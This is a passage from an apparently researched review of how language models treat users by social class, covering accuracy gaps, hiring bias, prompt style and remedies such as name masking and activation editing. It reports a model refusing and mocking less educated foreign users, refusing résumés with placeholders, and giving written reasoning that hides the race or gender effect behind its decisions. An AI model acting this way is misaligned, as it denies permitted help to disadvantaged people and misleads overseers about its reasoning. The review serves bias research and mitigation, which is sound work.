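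On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated users and for the non-native speakers than without a biography. On SciQ, Claude was clearly less accurate for the less educated users. Llama's drop was significant only for Alexei, and only by a lenient standard (p < 0.1), while GPT-4's was not significant. An MIT News article, *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* (2026), overstated the result by reporting significant drops in all three models on both sets of questions.

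Jimmy differs from Dr Williams in dialect, hobbies and home town as well as education. Another experiment therefore used pairs of biographies with similar wording and identical hobbies, where only the level of education differed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and questions | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
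|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2% | 76.5% | 74.1% | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.2% |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1% | 48.5% | 45.7% | 48.4% | 50.1% |

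Claude had the largest gap, on the science questions in SciQ. It answered 94.8% correctly for the educated Iranian and 69.3% for the less educated one, a gap of more than 25 percentage points, compared with only 2.4 points between the two Americans. GPT-4 showed no significant drop for anyone. Llama did worse on SciQ with every biography, and among the Americans it did worse for the more educated one, so adding any biography seems to have lowered its accuracy. The significance tests compared each biography with no biography, so they are a poor guide to whether the small gap between the two Americans is real.

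The wording of a biography also made a big difference. In another experiment, with different biographies of less educated Iranians, Claude answered about 80% of the science questions correctly, roughly ten points more than in the table. Llama answered 89% to 90% correctly for highly educated Americans whose biographies imitated those on real doctoral students' web pages, compared with 67.4% in the table. GPT-4, which seemed unaffected by education in the table, scored two to three points lower on SciQ with each biography of a less educated person in the other experiment. Results from one biography are therefore weak evidence about everyone with little schooling, and education is only one part of class.

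### Refusals and condescension

Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a biography. But it refused only 3.0% from less educated Americans and 3.3% from more educated ones, so low education alone didn't make refusals more common. GPT-4 almost never refused, and Llama refused less than 2% of the time for every group. Refusals counted as incorrect, so part of Claude's lower accuracy came from withholding answers that it gave to other users. For example, when a villager asked when ovulation usually occurs, Claude replied that the question didn't fit his interests in fishing and old cars.

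Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and judged 43.7% of those to less educated users condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with less than 1% of those to highly educated users. Some of their examples suggest that Claude misunderstood the task and treated the user's biography as a role to play. One response begins with a stage direction about speaking in broken English, and another includes an apology that "my schoolin' mostly focused on more practical things". Playing the role could lead Claude to give a wrong answer because the person described wouldn't know the right one. That would still be bad service, but it is less likely to happen to users who ask a question without describing themselves first.

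Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on reinforcement learning with human raters. Raters who know little about a topic may reward an answer that confirms what they already believe, so a model could learn to tell less educated users what they expect to hear. Training might also discourage a model from answering someone it could mislead, but the experiment tested neither idea.

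The paper by Poole-Dayan and colleagues appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large annual AI conference, in March 2026. The results are older than their publication date, because the models are from 2024.

### What newer models do with a stated background

No one seems to have repeated the experiment exactly on models from 2025 or 2026. Newer studies cover related questions, and some state a person's income or other signs of class directly.

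*Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to David's situation. It tested how GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 and a small version of GPT-OSS explain mathematics and science to students. The study used 100 Indian and 100 American student profiles, each giving income, type of college, gender, disability and other characteristics, but no information about ability. In one task, the models chose which of five worked problems, from easy to hard, suited the student. In the other, they wrote an explanation of a problem.

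Gupta, Patil and colleagues measured the difficulty of the explanations by averaging three readability formulas. One of them is the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59.

GPT-4o mini's explanations of problems from India's engineering entrance exam had an average reading grade level of 10.68 for low-income Indian students and 11.11 for high-income ones. For American students, the averages were 10.62 and 11.23. These gaps amount to about half a school year, or 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, on a scale where longer sentences and words raise the grade. Income had a significant effect in all four models, and the largest effect, 0.81 standard deviations, appeared when Qwen chose a level of difficulty for Indian students. The gap in explanations reached 2.55 grades when several disadvantages were combined, such as a low income, a disability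 and a less prestigious college.

A simpler explanation isn't necessarily worse, and many rich students might prefer it. The objection is that the models guessed at students' ability from their income. Readability formulas also don't measure accuracy. In the paper's own example, two students with very different profiles asked about a lamp and a capacitor connected in series to a 200-volt supply, with 100 volts across the lamp. The explanation for the privileged student scored 18.66 and the other scored 8.42, but both made the same mistake of subtracting 100 from 200 to get the capacitor's voltage. This is wrong because the two voltages don't peak at the same moment. The right figure is √(200² − 100²), or about 173 volts.

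Language models can give more cautious medical advice when a patient is described as having low social status. Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, kept one set of neurological symptoms fixed and changed the patient's insurance, job and housing. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini all sent lower-status patients to the emergency room more often, by 13 to 50 percentage points. When the only clue was a ZIP code, only Gemini treated patients differently, with a gap of 11.4 percentage points between poor and rich areas. The models' stated medical reasoning hardly changed, so a patient couldn't tell from it that status had affected the advice.

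Wong calls this difference protective, which is fair if the symptoms might be serious. But an unnecessary emergency visit can leave an uninsured American with a large bill. The experiment used only one set of symptoms, so it can't show whether the models would be as cautious about a poor patient's chest pain.

Information about a user can even improve answers. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, asked two models to solve programming problems for developers of different nationalities, genders and levels of experience. Compared with requests that didn't describe the developer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were correct less often, by 1.54 percentage points on average, while GPT-OSS's were correct more often for every type of developer, by 3.4 to 5.7 points. The study didn't vary class, but it confirms that a description of the user that is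 irrelevant to the task can raise or lower a model's accuracy.

People rarely begin a conversation by stating their income, which limits what all these experiments can show about ordinary use. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or race. Like Tonneau and colleagues, it found that the choice of cue could change the conclusion. Explicit statements led to more bias than subtler cues. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that a small Google model failed to complete requests more often when users stated that they were Black, but less often when the request was in a dialect. However, explicit information is more common with chatbots that save facts about users, because a job mentioned once may affect answers for months.

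### How people of different classes ask

In *The AI Gap*, a survey based on the ten-rung ladder, Bassignana and colleagues asked 1,000 people how they used language technology. They also asked each person for the last ten prompts they had sent to a chatbot, and collected 6,482 in total.

| Measure | Lower class | Middle class | Upper class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per prompt | 27.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 |
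| Average concreteness of words (1 to 5) | 2.66 | 2.63 | 2.57 |
| Prompts with greetings or polite phrases | 6.3% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Prompts with technical jargon | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.9% |

Upper-class people wrote shorter prompts than lower-class people, and the difference was statistically significant. Bassignana and colleagues suspect that upper-class people have larger vocabularies and so need fewer words, but they found no significant difference on several measures of vocabulary. The two groups may also have wanted different things. "What wine with red tuna belly" takes six words, while a request for help with a job application usually takes more.

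The scores for concreteness come from a list of 40,000 words that people rated from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). The upper class scored significantly lower than the other two groups. This fits Bernstein's theory, but a difference of 0.09 points would be impossible to notice in a single prompt. The differences in politeness and jargon weren't statistically significant, although the paper's abstract presents greetings and thanks as typical of lower-class users.

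Bassignana and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to guess a writer's class from the words in a prompt. It achieved an F1 score of 0.39, compared with 0.25 for always guessing the most common class. The prompts therefore contain some information about class, but a chatbot that relied on it would often misjudge individuals.

The topics people asked about differed more visibly. Lower-class users' questions about money included how to reduce debt and where to live cheaply, while upper-class users asked about cryptocurrency and how long to invest for. Middle- and upper-class people more often used chatbots for work, study, writing, coding and data analysis. Lower-class people used chatbots less often, and were more likely to use them for entertainment, brainstorming, general knowledge and casual conversation.

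The paper calls the association between class and frequency of use strong, which is an exaggeration. It rests on a chi-square test, and with nearly 1,000 people even a weak association can be statistically significant. A common measure of an association's strength is Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). With three classes and five levels of frequency, it is

V = √[χ² / (2N)] = √[67.79 / (2 × 997)] ≈ 0.18.

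The same calculation for tasks gives about 0.10. That test is also less reliable, because people could tick several tasks and the test counted each tick as a different person. None of these tests adjusts for age or occupation, even though an office worker has more documents to summarise than a cleaner, regardless of their attitudes to chatbots.

The participants in *The AI Gap* were all paid survey workers on Prolific, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than most people of their class. Some may have invented prompts or had a chatbot write them. The study's main limitation is that it measured use, not the quality of the answers. A longer prompt might get a better answer because it contains more detail, or a worse one because the important part is harder to find.

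### Whether phrasing changes the answer

The best recent evidence that phrasing matters concerns fluency in English, not class. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests for writing help that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese and had a language model translate each one into English at skill levels from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) on five dimensions: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). They gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 models with published parameters, and another model rated the answers from 1 to 5.

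One extra point on a dimension of fluency was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better. A model ten times as large gave answers about 0.21 points better. If the effects are proportional, moving from the lowest to the highest level on the most influential dimension would add about 0.42 points (3 × 0.14), as much as using a model 100 times as large. Content and mechanics mattered most. Vocabulary and grammar mattered less, and among requests with similar meanings, better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers.

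Requests with low content scores were supposed to be vague and underdeveloped, so they gave the models less information, and a human assistant would struggle with them too. These results therefore don't mean that models are biased against people who write badly. The effect of spelling and punctuation is more troubling, since errors in them often leave the meaning intact. The ratings are only moderately reliable, with a correlation of 0.55 between the rating model's scores and those of two people on a sample of 100 answers.

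Zhou and colleagues also found that models seldom copied spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but tended to match a request's level of vocabulary and organisation. Someone who asks for help with a job application because he finds writing difficult may therefore get a correctly spelled letter that is still poorly organised.

The figures don't apply directly to class, because the fluency levels were deliberately far apart, while Bassignana and colleagues found only slight differences between native speakers of different classes. Working-class English also has its own grammar and isn't a failed attempt at the standard. The study makes it plausible that some users lose out because of their phrasing, but no one has measured how much of that loss falls on working-class users.

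### When a model imitates a class

An assistant may also have to write in a user's voice, for example to finish a social media post. In February 2026, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues tested this on the Reddit posts and YouTube captions they had sorted into lower and upper class by topic, such as frugality or golf. They gave Gemma 3, Mistral Small 3.2, Qwen3 and GPT-5 the first 25 words of each text, had them write the rest, and compared the result with the original.

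The comparison covered 94 stylistic features, such as word length, the share of pronouns and the number of words that appear only once. For each feature, the researchers calculated how often it occurred in the models' text relative to the originals. On Reddit, 31 features differed significantly between the two groups of human writers, so the models had a real pattern to reproduce.

The models received three versions of the instructions. The first was only to write a completion, the second was to match the style, tone and diction as well, and the third also included the writer's socioeconomic status, lower or upper. The first two gave similar results. The models reproduced some differences between the groups, such as the larger share of pronouns and adverbs in the lower group, but missed many others. For example, people in the upper group used longer words, but the models used words of about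 the same length for both groups.

Naming the class made all four models exaggerate the difference in word length, giving the lower group shorter words than its members used and the upper group longer ones. Some other changes went in the wrong direction. The upper group wrote less in the original posts, but Mistral and Qwen wrote longer texts for it and shorter ones for the lower group. The lower group had also used more words that appear only once, perhaps because of slang, but Mistral and Qwen gave it fewer.

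These errors make sense if the models were drawing on a stereotype. The 25 words were the same with and without the label, and the label contained no new information about how a particular person writes. But it could prompt the model to use its general idea of lower-class writing, apparently that it is short and simple. If an assistant has stored that David is a warehouse worker, it might make his post plainer than anything he would write himself.

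More text from the writer didn't help much. In a smaller test with Gemma, the researchers gave it 20, 40, 60 or 80 words and averaged the size of its errors across features:

error = average of |log(rate in the model's text / rate in the original)|.

On the logarithmic scale, using a feature twice as often as the writer counts as the same size of error as using it half as often. The error changed little as the sample grew. With an 80-word sample, it was smaller for the upper group than for the lower one, which may mean that upper-class style is easier for the model to imitate. This result comes from one model, so it is only weak evidence.

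The study's larger weakness is that it inferred class from topics. Not everyone in a frugality forum is poor, and the topics may also affect style. Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues argue that topics don't affect the features they measured, because those features concern grammar and style. That seems doubtful, since someone explaining why they can't pay the rent will naturally use "I", "my" and many verbs, while someone comparing golf clubs will use more nouns, even if both are equally rich. Some of the 31 differences may therefore be due to topic rather than class.

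This objection doesn't undermine the finding that the models reacted to the label, since only the label changed. But the claim that the models exaggerated real class differences depends on whether the two groups belong to the classes the study assumes they do. To test that claim, researchers would need texts on the same subject from people who had reported their class.

### Who has which assistant

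Even an assistant that treated all its users identically could put some people at a disadvantage if they had a worse version of it or none at all. Bassignana and colleagues asked which devices people used every day. Smartphones were about equally common in all three classes, but middle- and upper-class people were more likely to use laptops, tablets and smartwatches. Writing a report or a program is more awkward on a phone than on a laptop, which may be one reason lower-class people used chatbots less for such tasks.

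*The AI Gap* assumes that richer people find it easier to pay for AI services. That is reasonable, but its analysis covers devices, frequency and purposes and doesn't compare subscriptions, so it can't show how many lower-class users had only a free version. A survey from 2025 would be a poor guide to paid and free use in 2026 anyway. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Daepp and Counts that found signs of a gap in ChatGPT use between richer and poorer parts of the United States. Regional figures can't show who within a region uses ChatGPT or pays for it.

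If poorer people do tend to use weaker models, the effect could easily exceed that of any bias in the models. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 answered 81.0% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly when the prompt included no user biography, while the small Llama model answered 44.1% correctly. That 37-point gap compares with a gap of about 2.5 points between Claude's results for the more and less educated American. Both models are long out of date, and the gap between today's free and paid services may be much smaller. But the comparison shows why a company can't judge how well it serves poorer customers by testing only its best model.

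### Could worse answers and lower use reinforce each other?

Both papers by Bassignana and colleagues suggest that poor service could discourage people from using AI. They rely on the Technology Acceptance Model, a 1989 theory that people adopt a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. If David's chatbot keeps misunderstanding him, he may give up on it. He would then get less practice at asking, and developers would have fewer conversations with people like him to learn from, so the next version might not suit him any better.

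A small difference in satisfaction could lead to a large difference in use over time. In a hypothetical example where 95% of middle-class users and 90% of working-class users continued each month, about 54% (0.95¹²) of the first group would still be using the chatbot after a year, compared with about 28% (0.90¹²) of the second.

This cycle is a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, rate the answers they received and record whether they kept using the assistant. *The AI Gap* surveyed people once and didn't rate any answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues rated answers to imaginary people, so they couldn't observe whether anyone stopped using an assistant. Lower use may have other causes, such as jobs that involve little writing, a lack of time or concerns about privacy.

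Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe a different cycle, in which the people who rely on chatbots most receive the worst information. This seems to conflict with the survey, where lower-class people used chatbots less. Both ideas could be true of different people or at different stages, but the harm would differ, because people who stop using chatbots miss their benefits, while those who depend on a bad one may act on false advice.

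Assistants could also narrow the gap between classes. A person who can't afford a solicitor gains more from decent free advice about a deposit than someone who can, even if the richer person would get a slightly better answer. Developers may not notice either effect. Bassignana and colleagues point out that tasks more common among higher-status users, such as summarising text and solving mathematical problems, usually have reference answers that make scoring easy. Scoring open-ended conversation, which was more common among lower-class users, depends more on human judgement, so developers could more easily miss a decline in its quality.

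## Ways to measure and reduce the two problems

Names and sociolects need separate remedies. Researchers have often tested remedies for names, but nearly always for gender or race, so their results apply to class only by analogy. They have tested remedies for sociolects much less.

### Hiding the name

The simplest remedy is a program that finds the names in an application and replaces them with a placeholder before the model reads it. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried this on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Five models scored each résumé from 1 to 10 under 12 men's and 12 women's names, and the résumés scored 0.16 points higher on average with women's names. Hiding the names removed almost the whole gap in the four models that accepted the placeholder.

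That result was certain in advance, because removing the name made a man's and a woman's application identical. The experiment is more informative about side effects. The filter found every name, and hiding names didn't raise or lower scores in general. But GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, apparently because the placeholder clashed with the model's safety training. If an employer's software treated a refusal as a rejection, it would reject good applicants because of the placeholder.

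A filter that misses some names could also do harm. In the Chilean study, Qwen scored profiles with any surname lower than profiles without one, so an applicant whose name the filter missed would be at a disadvantage. Filters probably miss unusual spellings more often than common names, so working-class applicants might suffer most.

### What an application reveals without a name

Real applicants differ in more than their names. For *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two genders. The models they tested identified ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.93 to 1.00 and gender with scores of 0.91 to 0.98.

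Languages seemed to reveal ethnicity. When Tan and colleagues deleted information about languages, Gemini 3 Flash's F1 score for ethnicity fell from about 0.97 to 0.13. But they deleted it last, when no other clue remained, so the test couldn't show what the other clues reveal by themselves. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested such clues with 620 Australian résumés that all listed English as the only language and differed only in a short passage about community activities and interests. Nine models still identified the intended background 76% of the time. They always identified it when the clues were obvious, but when the clues were faint, individual models' success rates ranged from 9% to 69%.

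The two studies reached different conclusions about whether such clues affect decisions. Tan and colleagues found that résumés with clues typical of Chinese men usually did best, and those with clues typical of Malay or Indian women usually did worst. Chen and Xiao found that any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100. Part of the disagreement may come from how they measured the effect. In one of their two tests, Tan and colleagues counted how often each group's résumés got the top score for a job, so a one-point loss counted the same as a thirty-point loss.

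Forcing a model to choose between candidates can make it look biased when it isn't. When Chen and Xiao forbade ties, the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first, but the ratio of selection rates relative to an Anglo candidate was 0.39, which would look like severe discrimination. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of pairs equal.

Both studies concern ethnicity, but some details in a CV indicate class more directly. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated hiring committees in which copies of a model played different roles, such as recruiter and technical lead. The study added a university, a city or hobbies to real anonymised CVs and kept the experience and skills the same. Candidates from top-tier universities scored 0.14 to 0.32 points higher than those from bottom-tier ones, but hire rates differed by only 1 to 2 percentage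 points. In a later experiment, similar committees hired more than 90% of candidates, which leaves little room for hire rates to differ. If an employer were more selective, the same gap in scores might lead to a larger gap in hire rates.

A degree from a famous university may be legitimate evidence of ability, so deleting it may remove useful information. Parents' education is harder to defend as a criterion. Every model in *FairCoder* (2025) gave college applicants higher scores if their parents had advanced degrees, whereas Nghiem and colleagues found a preference for first-generation students. An employer who wants to hide applicants' class would have to decide separately whether to delete each such detail, and clues in ordinary prose are hard to remove without deleting the whole passage.

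### Asking the model to be fair

Instructions are easier to use than filters but work less well. Hoffstedde and colleagues told the models, in Japanese, to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely. The gap between women's and men's names fell from 0.162 to 0.137 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found a likely reason why earlier studies had been more encouraging. With short, artificial prompts, its four anti-bias instructions reduced differences by race and gender to almost nothing. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Despite the instructions, interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring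 Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

The models' explanations didn't reveal this bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. Tan and colleagues found that asking for a short explanation before the verdict didn't reliably reduce bias.

More specific instructions may work better. Zhao and colleagues scored their simulated committees by combining signs of unequal treatment at every stage. A general reminder about bias raised the score from 8.59 to 10.07. Instructions that targeted problems the researchers had already found, such as treating a career gap as suspicious, lowered it to 2.38. But these instructions had the least effect on a tendency that matters for class bias, which is that the models treat universities, cities and hobbies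 as evidence of ability.

General training in good behaviour isn't a reliable fix either, because training that reduces bias in one task may not reduce it in another. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compared models before and after the stage that teaches them to follow instructions and human preferences. Demographic effects on hiring were small before this stage and much larger after it, when models favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. At OpenAI, by contrast, reinforcement learning greatly reduced gender stereotypes in chat.

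### Swapping names in the training text

Another approach changes the training text to try to keep the association from forming. If the text keeps placing Charlotte at Oxford and Kayleigh on the night shift, a program can swap the two names in half of the documents, so that each name appears in both settings. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) developed this method for gender in *It's All in the Name* and tested it on word vectors.

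Swapping a very common name for a rare one would distort how often each appears, and the rare name would take on the common one's associations. Swapping a strongly male name for one that both sexes use would often leave the gender unchanged. Hall Maudslay and colleagues therefore plotted each name by the number of men and the number of women who had it in American records. An algorithm then paired 2,500 men's names with 2,500 women's names, keeping the total distance between paired names as small as possible. For class, the axes could be the numbers of working-class and middle-class families who chose each name.

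The benefits were uneven. In vectors trained on news text, a standard measure of the stereotype linking men with maths and women with art fell from 1.32 to −0.19, where zero means no stereotype. The stereotype linking men's names with careers and women's names with family fell only from 1.74 to 1.45. That is discouraging for names like Kayleigh, because it was the only one of the three tests that used first names.

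Results for newer models are weaker still. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, filtered stereotypes out of a text collection, balanced how often it mentioned different groups, and continued training several models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the edited text. The models did not consistently improve on tests of bias. Görge and colleagues also warn that continued training on any text can change a model's score, so a fair comparison needs a second copy trained on the unedited collection. The corrected text may be too little to undo what a model learned from the far larger amount of text it was originally trained on.

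Swapping also makes some sentences false. Swapping names by class might change Charlotte Brontë to Kayleigh Brontë, and a model trained on enough such sentences would be less accurate about English novels.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the model's activations while it read an application. They collected activations from artificial examples that differed in race or gender and subtracted one group's average from the other's. After some rescaling, this gave a direction u of length 1 for each characteristic in every layer. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. For each token, they then replaced the activations v with

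v′ = v − (v · u − b) u.

Suppose, for example, that applications with upper-class names average 6 along the class direction and those with working-class names average 2, so b is 4. Kayleigh's letter measures 1.5 and Charlotte's measures 6.5. The formula adds 2.5 to Kayleigh's and subtracts 2.5 from Charlotte's, so both measure 4. It doesn't change the activations in other directions.

The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the résumé had no name and the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni group, so it may cover clues that remain when names are hidden. Two of the four models lost less than half a percentage point on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the two versions of Gemma 3 lost 1.1 and 3.7 points.

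Karvonen and Marks didn't test class, and their method might not work well for it. Class is often less distinct than gender in a model's activations. A direction calculated from names like Kayleigh and Charlotte could also reflect the bearer's likely age or the name's rarity, so the edit would remove the wrong thing. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so an employer who rents a commercial model can't use it unless the provider applies it.

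Some information can survive such edits. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports an experiment that pushed Llama 2's activations from one gender towards the other. Three simple methods changed which gendered words the model was more likely to use, but new probes could still detect the original gender 89% to 99% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit. A more complex method lowered this to 63%, though it also made a person's profession harder to detect. Because these edits aimed at the opposite gender rather than a neutral midpoint, they don't directly test Karvonen and Marks's method, but the results are a good reason to check a model's decisions as well as its activations after an edit.

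The edit may also be unnecessary. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), models represented the expertise of demographic groups differently but hired them at rates that didn't differ significantly. An employer whose model behaves this way has no hiring gap to correct, although the model might show a gap on a different task.

### Better service for working-class speakers

David's bank needs a speech recogniser trained on more speakers like him. Cercas Curry and colleagues observe that most language data come from city dwellers, university students and middle- or upper-class sources such as newspapers. They cite a 2020 project that collected speech in low-resource languages from low-income workers. The project obtained good data and gave the workers extra income.

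How a project pays people can affect whose speech it collects. If it pays only for recordings that pass a quality check, people with old phones or noisy homes will earn less for the same effort and may drop out. An hourly rate avoids that. Transcribers also need instructions to write down exactly what speakers said. If they change "we was" to "we were", the recogniser will learn to do the same.

Adapting a recogniser usually means continuing its training on the new recordings. The test should use speakers who are not in the training data, because a system can learn the voices of particular people without getting better at their sociolect. It should also include other groups, since extra training on one variety can make a model worse at another.

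Developers will notice such changes only if they report results by class. Suppose 90% of a service's callers are middle class, and its word error rate is 5% for them and 20% for everyone else. If callers in both groups speak the same amount on average, the overall rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5%. An update that cuts the middle-class rate to 4% lowers the overall rate to 5.6%. The company can then announce an improvement even though David's calls are as bad as before.

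Measured reductions in class disparities are hard to find. The nearest result concerns text in African American English, a variety linked with race. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that changing the activations of six language models reduced their preference for standard phrasing by 7% to 21%. This worked better than additional training on dialect text, and the models' standard English remained largely fluent. However, the percentages are based on the probabilities the models assign to each phrasing, so they don't show whether the models' answers improved. A recogniser for working-class speech would also need its own test.

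### Designing a sound test for class

Names and sociolects require different measures of class. An employer's model responds to the class a name suggests, regardless of what the applicant's family earned, so a test of names should use the class people associate with each name. A test of how well a system serves speakers of different sociolects requires data on the users' actual class.

| | Test of names | Test of service |
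|---|---|---|
| What varies | Only the name on an application | The speech or writing of real users |
| How to establish class | Ratings by people in the same country, checked against birth records | Users' own reports of income, education and occupation |
| What counts as one case | A name | A person |
| What to repeat for a baseline | The same application under the same name | The same recording or request |

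A name test should use many names per class, because any single name has quirks. Suppose that names of the same class differ from each other with a standard deviation of σₙ, and that repeated answers to one request vary with a standard deviation of σᵣ. With k names in each class and m requests per name, the standard error of the difference between two classes is

SE = √[2 × (σₙ² / k + σᵣ² / (k × m))].

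Suppose quality scores have a standard deviation of 1 point between names in the same class (σₙ) and 3 points between requests using the same name (σᵣ). With two names per class and 1,000 requests per name, the estimated difference between classes has a standard error of about 1.0 point. Using twenty names per class with 100 requests each takes the same total number of requests but reduces the standard error to about 0.33. With only two names per class, more requests per name cannot reduce the standard error below 1.0.

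The names in both classes should suggest the same race, sex and age, and be similar in popularity, length and number of tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei also matched names on spelling features and on how strongly each name was associated with its group. Rare names without a class association, like those in the Chilean study, provide a further check. Researchers should get the ratings before running the test, since Americans perceive little class difference between many white names.

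Models can give different answers to identical requests, so tests that compare names need a baseline for this noise. Young and Matthews cite a study in which a clinical AI system chose a different action in 8.7% of pairs of identical requests. For six models, the figures ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. If 9% of a model's decisions change when Charlotte replaces Kayleigh, just as many might change when the request is repeated with Kayleigh's name. Young and Matthews recommend testing each configuration that people will use, and using the same random seed for both versions of a request so that chance accounts for less of the difference between them.

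The test should cover both detailed and sparse applications, because a name may matter more when a model has little other information. Researchers should allow ties and report any forced choices separately. They can also fix their analysis plan in advance, to avoid choosing a convenient analysis afterwards. Abdullah X ran 5,180 exploratory prompts, then fixed the prompts, models and analysis plan before collecting the main results.

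For research with participants, Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend objective measures of class. They cite the American Psychological Association's advice to ask about education, income, occupation, family size and relationships, as well as subjective status. If those questions are too intrusive, they suggest using at least the ten-rung ladder. For text from social media, researchers should describe who uses the platform and be careful with job titles in profiles, because people with prestigious jobs are more likely to list them. If participants agree to answer both, it is best to use the objective questions and the ladder together, since nobody has established which predicts language better.

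### The risk of profiling

Data and tools for finding class bias can also help someone infer a person's class. Cercas Curry and colleagues call for new tools that identify class distinctions in text, arguing that these would make language technology fairer and help social scientists. A lender could use the same tools to guess which customers are poor from the way they write. The activation edit has the same problem, because to cancel the class direction a program must first calculate v · u, which is an estimate of how upper class the applicant seems.

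Telling a model a user's class can lead it to offer them less. In *Where Should I Study?* (2025), models recommended universities to people whose profiles gave an economic class. The reputation score of Mistral's recommendations was 41% lower for "Low-Class" profiles than for "High-Class" ones. Many prestigious universities offer scholarships, and students may not apply if those universities are never recommended to them, though cheaper or nearer universities may still be sensible advice for someone with little money.

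Avoiding data on class would do little to protect people, because models already infer class from jobs and other clues. A company that never measures class also can't discover that its service fails poorer customers. A reasonable compromise is to ask volunteers about their class, keep their answers in a separate test collection and publish results only for groups. A product rarely needs to guess an individual user's class. For example, a speech recogniser can learn a user's pronunciation without storing a class label for them.

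### Class in discrimination law

European law gives patchy protection on grounds close to class. Görge and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires developers to look for biases in data, particularly against groups protected by the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter prohibits discrimination on grounds including "social origin", "property" and "birth". On that reading, bias checks should cover class where the Act applies, although Görge and colleagues tested their method only on gender, religion and age.

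The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The main EU directives on discrimination at work cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but not class. Some countries go further. France's labour code prohibits discrimination because of a person's surname, place of residence or apparent economic vulnerability, though it doesn't list first names such as Kevin.

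Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics, including race, sex, age and disability, but not class. The Act also contains a duty for public bodies to consider socioeconomic disadvantage in strategic decisions. This duty took effect in Scotland in 2018 and in Wales in 2021, but it gives an individual like Kayleigh no right to sue an employer.

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An applicant rejected for a name that suggests both poverty and race might have a claim based on race, while one rejected for a working-class white name would probably have none. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, which compare selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity. An employer could pass such an audit without testing for class. Zhao and colleagues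 add that audits of final outcomes can miss unequal treatment earlier in the process, such as the higher scores their committees gave to graduates of top universities.

Data protection law has a similar gap. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to information about race, health, religion and several other matters, but not to income or class as such. This makes it easier for researchers to collect data for a class audit, but also for companies to profile their poorer customers.
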